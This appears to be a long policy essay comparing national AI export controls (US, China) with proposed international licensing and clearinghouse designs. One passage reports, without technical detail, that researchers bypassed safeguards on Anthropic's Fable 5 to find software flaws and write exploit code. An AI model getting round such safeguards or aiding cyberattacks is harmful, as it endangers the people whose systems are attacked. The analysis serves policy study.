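It also introduced the control on the weights of closed models, which Perkins Coie describes as a worldwide licence requirement. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no model had reached the threshold of 10^26 computing operations when the rule came out. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold was to rise as they improved, presumably because licensing a model achieves little when anyone can download an equally good one.

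Nvidia and Oracle fought the framework, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". They had money at stake, but they also argued on strategic grounds that caps would push most of the world towards Chinese suppliers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the changes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from partners and allies as well as from industry.

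The framework was probably the national policy closest to what supporters of an international body want, because it had published categories and a route to better treatment. But a single government wrote it, and the next one dropped it within four months.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally repealed the framework only in November 2026, in the same rule that extended licensing to data centres serving Chinese companies. The repeal removed the list entry for model weights. The new data-centre control applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a model.

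The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than this amount to Chinese-headquartered companies. Splitting the work among several sites doesn't avoid the requirement, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips arrive. Centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

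The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies to Brazil and Thailand even though the United States designates them major non-NATO allies. Companies with headquarters in the United States can build in these five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports. If a country tolerates evasion, possible penalties include import restrictions and further licence requirements.

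This rule shows the supplier's power clearly. Five governments learned that their access to the most important input to AI had changed, and their firms fared worse than American ones. They can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual.

### China's draft controls

China is now claiming a similar right over its own technology. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The list is a draft, but exporters must register exports of the listed technologies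 in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The draft covers the deployment of a restricted model overseas, but not its use by foreigners through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.

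Chinese open-weight models are the main fallback for countries that fear losing access to American ones. If the draft becomes law, these countries could keep the models they have already downloaded but might need Beijing's approval for the next generation. They would then depend on two suppliers, which is better than depending on one but does not make them independent. The United States had taken the opposite position on access through a programming interface four months earlier.

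### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

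At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened prosecution. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

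The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Lawrence reported for Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told reporters that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

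Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that when the company later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept from American allies an ability that anyone could get from a Chinese model.

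On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The public, at home and abroad, still had access to neither model. On the same day OpenAI limited the launch of its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, although an executive order of June 2 had described pre-release review as voluntary.

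The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refused harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research.

A supporter of national control can point out that the government reacted to a reported danger within about a day, then obtained a fix and withdrew the order in less than three weeks. An international board would probably not move as fast. But the government was fast partly because it skipped steps. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that even if the technical case was sound, the government had no trusted procedure for checking one company's claims about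 another's product. He also notes the hostility between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had sought limits on military use of its models, but his argument doesn't depend on the order being retaliation.

### Is using a model an export?

The order raised the legal question of whether a foreign customer's access to Fable counts as an export when the weights stay in the country. Any licensing system for AI would have to answer that question. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel for the Commerce Department to treat such access as an export.

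The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a military-intelligence service in certain countries, such as China or Russia. Neither provision fits the letter easily. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using that regulation to cover every foreigner in every country. The regulations define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify the item.

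BIS's past statements are perhaps the biggest obstacle. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Companies have built cloud businesses on those opinions. The House's remote-access bill also suggests that BIS lacks authority over remote use, since lawmakers would have had little reason to give it a power it already had.

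The government can reasonably argue that an export need not cross a border, since US law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". If a foreign customer gets working attack code from a model, the danger is the same wherever the server is. But this is a stronger argument for controlling particular answers than for controlling all use of the model, since the great majority of answers would be harmless.

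Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The government lifted the order a week later. The November rule does not raise the question of authority, because it licenses only the chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

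### A regime of allied producers

Some who favour supplier control think the United States relies too much on acting alone. Wolf and Weinstein warn that controls that one country imposes on foreign companies "eventually prove ineffective and counterproductive" and cause needless friction with allies. Wolf ran the US export-control system as a senior Commerce official from 2010 to 2017. The fifth regime he and Weinstein propose would bring together the relatively small group of allies that, in their view, produce almost all the technologies of concern.

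The new regime would supplement the existing four. Its members would agree on the controls that Russia blocks at Wassenaar. They would also address issues that the older regimes mostly leave alone, including China's use of civilian technology for its military and the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights.

Wolf and Weinstein expect a full regime to take many years, so they would start with national law. Most allied governments can control little beyond the items on the regimes' lists, so officials may have no legal way to stop a sale even when they are convinced the buyer is dangerous. Wolf and Weinstein therefore propose ten standards for each ally to adopt. Governments would gain the power to control unlisted items quickly and to direct controls at particular countries, buyers and uses. Licensing officials would coordinate their policies and share declassified versions of secret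 information. Allies would reduce the paperwork on trade with one another and promise not to use controls for purely protectionist ends.

Supporters of this view answer the complaint that officials have no time for this by saying that legislatures should pay for more officials, because every alternative will cost more in the end. They take the fear of Chinese retaliation more seriously, and answer that a coalition can reduce the harm, as other countries did for Lithuania when China punished it in a dispute over Taiwan. This answer seems weaker for a country like South Korea, which they want as a leader of the project and which sells far more to China than Lithuania does.

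The plan deals well with undercutting, since the refrigerator sale in Finland would have been much harder if every producer had matching powers and shared its warnings. But each government would still issue its own licences, and the standards include no obvious way to restrain the strongest member. The June order, which treated a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer alike, would have violated the spirit of a promise to ease trade among allies, and the other members could have done little except protest.

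### Would allies build their own?

Supplier control may defeat itself over time, because even friendly countries look for substitutes when one government can cut off their access. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that in June allied governments and businesses lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. HSF Kramer advises companies to plan for suddenly losing American models they depend on.

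Satellite navigation is the usual comparison. GPS belongs to the US military, which deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. The European Union still approved the development of Galileo in 2002, because it wanted the industry and jobs as well as protection against being cut off. The two sides agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible, and Galileo began its first services in December 2016. By then the United States no longer had a monopoly over satellite navigation among its allies, but they were still its allies.

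Galileo is a less worrying precedent for supplier states than it first appears. It took well over a decade, and Europe could tolerate the delay because a navigation signal from 2016 only had to match a system whose basic design was decades old. In AI, the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who think only a handful of states could keep up. A government that started a national AI project in 2026 could easily spend billions and still be behind.

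But allies may be able to download a substitute instead of building one. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, with the leading closed models in July 2026. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3 is clearly weaker, but a ministry that lost its American supplier overnight would still find it useful. Allies can therefore find a substitute much more quickly than they could for GPS, and it would probably be Chinese.

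Defenders of supplier control can reply that supplier states could publish their criteria for cutting off access, so that allies can predict a refusal. Anthropic proposes to score each method of bypassing safeguards by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On the company's own evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure. Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency for AI, with emergency powers, safeguards against capture by industry and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. Either reform would have improved the handling of the June case, but a later government could still change the criteria, as happened with the diffusion framework.

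Supplier states could also exempt their allies. The framework did this for 18 countries and offended many of those it left out. If the exemption covers access to a running model, the company must be able to tell allied users from others. Anthropic could not do so in June, and has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee might promise a month's notice, written reasons and continued service for hospitals and power grids during a dispute. An ally would still have to trust the supplier to keep its word in a crisis, when breaking it would be most tempting. The United States partly solved this problem for GPS in 2007, when it announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature that degraded the civilian signal, so the promise not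 to degrade it no longer depended on the goodwill of whoever was president. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to let an ally hold a copy of the weights in its own data centre. The ally could then keep running the model whatever Washington decided, but Washington could no longer withdraw the model if it proved dangerous or if the ally let the weights leak.

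## The view that an international agency should license transfers

An ally that doubts a single supplier's promises might prefer a system in which an outside agency helps control transfers. Researchers published four detailed designs for such a system between 2023 and 2025. Most give an international body less power to decide who may have the technology than the popular name "IAEA for AI" suggests. An agency judges whether a country is fit to receive advanced AI, or a council writes the export rules, and national governments still license each sale. Only a draft treaty meant to halt the development of more powerful AI requires an international body to approve every shipment of chips.

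### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country has put the agreed safety standards into law and can enforce them.

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible version of the standards, in which a certified country's own regulator would issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover any model trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations, and the developer would have to describe the data, methods and hardware beforehand. The second would be for companies that train on a large scale, and would depend on their security and past record. The third would be for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, whose operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

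The model is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines but leaves it to governments to bar airlines from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list. It examines both what a country's laws require and what its system achieves, and Trager and colleagues want the AI organisation to do the same.

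Members would enforce the certificate through trade restrictions. They would refuse AI products if any country in the supply chain lacked a certificate, and could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. The export ban looks more practical than the import ban, because a customs officer can check where a shipment of chips is going but can hardly tell which model helped to write the software in an imported car.

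Members would be tempted to leave enforcement to one another, because banning sales to uncertified buyers costs each country's exporters money. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept selling to uncertified buyers would lose its own certificate, so members would enforce the rules by default and would need a collective decision to stop. They admit that this version is harder to launch and that it could collapse if one very large market left.

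Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for a country to receive exports, because governments already restrict chips for other reasons. The United States, for example, could still block the sale of 20,000 chips to a certified country with a perfect compliance record.

Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, which would save them the cost of building an expert regulator. This arrangement might also make their certificates more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his inspectors to the firm that checks a lift, because people would trust a sign less if it said the building's owner had done the inspection.

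The design covers only civilian AI, meaning all systems except those built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expect military arms control to take longer. The limit leaves a large gap for exports, because a country could earn its certificate with exemplary rules for companies even if its army trained models without following any of them.

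### Safeguards first, then chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency and a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set safeguards (agreed safety and security rules), monitor whether countries comply with them, and help spread the benefits of AI. The treaty would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not been found to comply with the safeguards.

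This agency would examine companies more closely than the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would. It would begin by comparing what developers publish with what they promised, and might eventually send auditors into data centres. A state that failed its assessment could correct the problems and ask for a new one. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer that cannot keep buying them soon falls behind. The burden on other trade would be small, since the chips concerned make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

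Belfield would build the Secure Chips Agreement out of existing export controls, in four phases:

1. Supplier states give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one.
2. Every company that handles a chip signs for it, so the last recorded holder answers for any diversion. Auditors check factories, sellers and data centres at random.
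3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. These could reveal a chip's location, limit how many chips can work together, or stop a chip from working without regular approval.
4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency or fail its safeguards.

The international agency has no influence over exports until the fourth phase. Before then, supplier states would mainly enforce their existing controls better, and they could stop after the third phase with much tighter control and no new obligations to anyone. Belfield sees this as an advantage because governments can strengthen their controls now and decide later whether to tie them to an agency, but buyers would have reason to worry that governments would never do so.

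Belfield doubts that China would join, given its rivalry with the United States, its anger about the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency made up of US allies seems more likely. The paper argues that China would still be better off under the agreement, which would give it a way to earn advanced chips, whereas the 2024 controls cut it off from them entirely.

That argument has since weakened. BIS has considered sales of the H200 chip to China case by case since January 2026, and its conditions don't address how China regulates its developers. The Emirati company G42 got its chips by bargaining directly with the US government. A state that can strike its own deal has little reason to admit inspectors, so the plan would work only if the suppliers stopped making such deals.

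### A council that writes the rules for national licences

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose giving governments a "pause button" for the training of dangerously powerful models. Their mechanisms include export licences, quotas on chip production and limits built into the chips. A Global AI Oversight Council would decide how powerful a chip must be to need a licence, keep the list of controlled chips, and sort buyers into classes that determine who may receive chips and how many. National agencies would judge each application by the type of chip, the buyer's class, the intended use and the quantity.

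The proposal is modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which leaves each government to judge the customer. Its buyer classes make it more like the American diffusion framework of January 2025, except that an international council would draw up the tiers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the G7, the OECD or the UN could convene the council, but the choice would largely decide whom it served. The G7 is a group of rich allies, whereas a UN council would presumably give China and the importing countries a say. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, belongs to none of the three.

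### A treaty in which every transfer needs approval

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. Superintelligence means AI that is better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four of the institute's staff, drafts a treaty to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

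The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would require a national licence. That limit is slightly below what developers used to train models near the leading edge in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

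Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Members would therefore have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could cross the reporting threshold, but training a forbidden model would be impractical.

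The transfer controls are meant to keep that inventory accurate. A member would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and a technical body set up by the treaty would have to approve the move. By default, the body would approve transfers to other members and refuse transfers to non-members.

Chipmaking machines would face a stricter test. Even a sale between members would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that acquired a chip industry and then withdrew could keep making chips.

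The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. As drafted, this seems to let China block an American sale of chips to Japan. The presumption of approval would make such a veto look hostile, but the article on transfers does not forbid it. Of the four designs, this is the only one with a real international licence, but the veto makes it the least neutral.

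A shipment without approval would breach the treaty. Members would respond to serious violations with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans, and could go as far as disrupting a project to build superintelligence. Non-members could still rent chips located in member states, because inspectors would monitor those chips, though the proposal leaves open a ban on this too.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the treaty yet and that their thresholds are guesses. The draft also depends on their judgement in August 2025 that existing models could do little to help create superintelligence, so members could safely keep running them. Models have become much more capable since then, and Scher and colleagues warned that a later agreement would need more intrusive controls on how people use existing models.

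### What an international licence would add

| Design | What needs approval | Who decides | Test | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A country | An international organisation | The country has adopted the standards and can enforce them | Members restrict trade with the country |
| Belfield | A country, including its developers and data centres | An international agency | Compliance with safeguards | Members may not send it large numbers of advanced chips |
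| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Each export of advanced chips | A national agency, under a council's rules | Type of chip, class of buyer, end use and quantity | An ordinary national refusal |
| Scher and colleagues | Every transfer of AI chips or chipmaking machines | An international body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Membership of the treaty, and for machines the risk of diversion or withdrawal | The transfer breaches the treaty |

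Suppose a country with good AI laws and honest regulators holds a certificate, and a new company there, whose owners have hidden their identity behind several shell companies, orders 20,000 chips. A supplier could learn almost nothing about this buyer from the certificate. Under the designs of Trager and colleagues and of Belfield, each supplier state would have to do its own investigation of the company, and if one refused to sell, another might still do so. An international licensing body would investigate once, and its decision would bind every supplier. It could also approve part of an order, perhaps 5,000 chips at first and the rest after an inspection, whereas a certificate is granted or refused for a whole country.

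The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would not do this especially well. It presumes approval for any chip sale between members because it relies on monitoring the chips after they arrive. To catch the shell company, an international official would need to apply the kind of test that Al Ramiah and colleagues assign to national agencies.

A licence could also apply after delivery. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs a set amount of computation and then shuts down or slows sharply until its owner obtains a new licence. A national regulator or a treaty body could issue the renewals and refuse them if the owner had moved the chips to a forbidden country. The authors think a version using firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, though a skilled attacker might defeat it. A more secure version would require new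 hardware.

Renewable licences would give an international body a power over delivered chips that no export authority has today. They would also make that body dangerous, because whoever controlled the renewals could shut down much of a country's AI. A government that fears being cut off by Washington would want to know exactly who controlled them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest something similar for model weights. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and nobody could use the finished model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. Exporting a new model would then require a licence. The scheme would not stop the developer from misusing the model in-house, and it could not control weights that are already public. The other designs that set rules for individual transfers concentrate on hardware, and deal much less with foreign customers' access to running models or with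 the know-how that engineers carry abroad.

Trager and colleagues prefer to certify countries mainly because of a different risk. International inspectors who examined the leading developers would learn how those companies train their models, and some of that knowledge would probably reach rivals. Historians believe some states used the IAEA to gain knowledge in this way. But the worry applies more to inspecting developers than to licensing chip sales. To judge a sale, officials need to know who the buyer is, where the chips will go and how well the site is protected, but not how anyone trains a model.

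Secret evidence is a harder problem for a licensing body, though the IAEA has some experience with it. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider reports from national intelligence services. A government could brief the director general and a few staff members privately, and the agency could still check the information independently. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that these protections led governments to share more. The arrangement depends on supplier states trusting the director general, and a buyer refused a transfer because of evidence that even the board had not seen would have good grounds to complain.

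Any of these designs would make inspection easier by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments need to cooperate with the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes this point about export controls in general. But it also acknowledges that international agreements may be unnecessary in the short term if the United States keeps its lead through strict chip controls and very strong protection of model weights. American regulation could then govern the most advanced AI by itself. That lead looks harder to keep now that a Chinese company has published a model as capable as Kimi K3.

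### The nuclear system behind the designs

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is required by its statute to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. This combination gives countries a reason to let inspectors in. Belfield wants the AI agency to have the same two tasks, with training, computing infrastructure and joint projects as the benefits.

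The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, added a rule about trade. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Its other members renounce nuclear weapons and in return gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article III, they accept the agency's safeguards on their nuclear material, and no member may supply them with such material, or with equipment specially made to process or produce it, unless the material will be under safeguards.

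A sale of reactor fuel therefore involves the agency and both governments. The buyer's government signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors check the declaration and monitor the material with seals (the agency has more than 23,000) and cameras (more than 1,400). The supplier's government confirms that the safeguards will cover the fuel and then decides under its own law whether to license the export.

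The IAEA does not vote on the sale. An AI agency that copied it faithfully would not license transfers either, and Belfield proposes roughly this kind of agency. People who want an international body to approve each sale need a different precedent.

The nuclear system also took a long time to build. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the model agreement for full inspections dates from the early 1970s. Belfield finds this gradual growth encouraging, but at the same pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would begin full inspections around 2040.

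### Disputes over the nuclear comparison

Critics of the comparison argue that governments had agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons by 1957 but have not agreed on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus, but expects tests of each new model to provide the missing evidence.

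Tests would help, though probably less than Belfield hopes. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government drew very different conclusions from the same findings about Fable 5, even though both are in the same country.

Trager and colleagues point to a deeper difference, which is that the nuclear powers had a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, whereas the leading AI states want different things, and some might use an inspectorate to study their rivals. They do see some shared interests, such as preventing a global catastrophe and keeping small groups from acquiring dangerous models.

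Another objection is that anyone can copy AI software, while uranium is a rare metal that inspectors can weigh. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for its training, which needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. By 2030 the largest training run could draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could watch the chips much as they watch the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

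This is a good answer as long as dangerous models need enormous training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate. If the estimate holds, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. A model that the draft treaty bans anyone from training today could then be trained in a run that nobody has to report.

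The treaty tries to solve this by banning or supervising research into more efficient training methods and better chips. Governments would have to keep track of the researchers who could do such work, and the authors estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Many people who would accept a licence for chips would reject these controls on research. But without them, a licensing body would have to keep lowering its thresholds until they covered ordinary computers.

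Some critics think the nuclear system is a poor model because it has failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and also built them. Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s, and that the agency uncovered undeclared Iranian enrichment facilities in the early 2000s. Belfield adds that most assessments judge the agency a success. A few failures in more than fifty years may well be acceptable for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues believe a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, which is why their treaty goes so much further than the nuclear one.

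The last major objection is that the nuclear bargain is unequal. Five states may keep their weapons and everyone else must accept inspections. A chip agreement would similarly divide the few countries that make advanced chips from the many that buy them. Belfield expects this objection and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent the arrangement. Belfield replies that American controls already apply worldwide, so an agreement would at least give buyers a path to better access.

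That would be an improvement on decisions made in Washington alone. But Trager and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors check only the claims of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency built the same way would inspect data centres in the Gulf but not those in the United States, where developers train many of the most powerful models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by putting the United States and China under the same limits as everyone else, although only those two would have a veto.

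The four designs also offer buyers less than the nuclear treaty, which promised peaceful technology in return for restraint. Trager and colleagues would have their organisation or a separate one share AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues mostly offer permission to own chips and to keep using existing models. None of the four designs obliges a supplier to sell anything to a country that has met every condition.

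## The view that a body should record and broker transfers, not forbid them

A country that fears losing its AI supply gains little from an agency that can refuse it chips but cannot make anyone sell them. A clearinghouse could address that fear by recording transfers, helping countries that lack chips or models find a supplier, and registering suppliers' promises not to cut customers off without a stated reason. Ho and colleagues have worked out much of the detail of brokering, and Woodward and Rogoyski have done the same for the promises, but neither paper proposes one body that does all three jobs.

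The political argument is that governments will share information long before they accept a veto. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement make all their own licensing decisions but report their refusals to one another. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

The other half of the argument is that most states fear being cut off more than they fear the spread of AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States and China, and by 2026 most of the G20 had a budget for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control. Even this spending often leaves a country dependent, since about 70 percent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed how suddenly access can end. This is good evidence that governments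 fear dependence, but weaker evidence that they fear dangerous AI less, because a government can spend money on its own to reduce dependence but can do little alone about dangerous AI.

### Notice

An exporter selling 20,000 chips to a foreign data centre might file a notice in two parts. Every member could read the open part, which would give the type of chip, the two countries, the quarter of delivery and the total computing power within a broad band. The sealed part, which only the clearinghouse's staff and the two governments would see, would name the buyer and its owners, the site, the intended use and any limits on re-export. The notice could omit the price and the chip's design, because nobody needs them to recognise a suspicious buyer.

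Other transfers would need different notices. A cloud company could report each foreign customer whose use passed a yearly threshold. A developer sending weights abroad could name the recipient and describe how it will protect them. Notices make little sense for individual chatbot users, but the developer could report which countries it serves and any plan to withdraw from one. Governments already post their decisions on genetically modified organisms in a comparable system, the Biosafety Clearing-House.

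The sealed part would be most useful for discovering that another government has refused the same buyer. Governments may not want to tell forty others which company they suspect. The staff could compare the sealed entries and alert only the two governments involved, or members could use cryptographic methods that compare two lists and reveal only the entries they share. Both methods would miss a buyer who registers a new company if they matched only names, so the notice also has to list owners and addresses, the details companies most want to keep private.

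### Matching

The Frontier AI Collaborative, one of four institutions that Ho and colleagues sketch, would be a partnership of governments and companies. It would buy access to leading models, or pay developers to adapt them, for countries that the market serves badly. A model may work poorly in a country's languages or cost too much there. To prevent imitation, developers also restrict deep access to their models, which can stop local researchers from building something useful. The Collaborative would pool money from its members and from development programmes, and work with local businesses and charities to find out what people need.

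A clearinghouse could borrow the advance market commitment from Gavi, the vaccine alliance. In this arrangement, buyers promise to purchase a product before anyone has made it. For example, several West African governments could jointly promise to pay for five years' use of a medical model that works well in Hausa and Yoruba. A developer would then know it had customers before spending money on training data.

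A country would apply by describing what it wanted to do, and the staff would first work out what it lacked, which often would not be a model. The weights of Kimi K3 are public, but its developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so a ministry that had downloaded them might only need someone to host the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language costs less than ten million. Suppliers would then make offers, and the body would help settle the terms. Some deals would involve three parties. In 2026, India got a supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates paid for and that runs on American chips. That deal didn't need a clearinghouse, but one could arrange similar deals for countries with fewer connections.

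The body would write safeguards into each contract, such as checks on who uses the system and protection for the weights. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that countries could get access in return for stricter regulation at home or limits on military AI. But a broker can attach conditions only to the deals it arranges. Countries can approach a supplier directly, so they will accept the conditions only if the broker offers a better deal than the open market, which probably means a subsidy.

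Dual-use technology makes the broker's job harder. Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative's models to do protective work, such as fixing security flaws in critical infrastructure, but they recognise that models capable of this would be exceptionally open to misuse. They suggest the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. It would then decide who may have its AI, much as a licensing body would, though a refused country could still buy AI elsewhere.

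Ho and colleagues also doubt that access is the main thing poor countries lack, because these countries may need electricity, education and local companies first. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which could expect to be among the Collaborative's paid suppliers, so their doubts about its value deserve some weight.

### Guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski take their model from agreements on the supply of energy and defence equipment. They want supplier states to publish their criteria for restricting access, consult before applying them, exempt allies and offer remedies. Governments would negotiate these assurances alone or in coalitions. A clearinghouse could add standard wording, a public list of who has promised what, and an outside opinion on whether a supplier has broken its promise.

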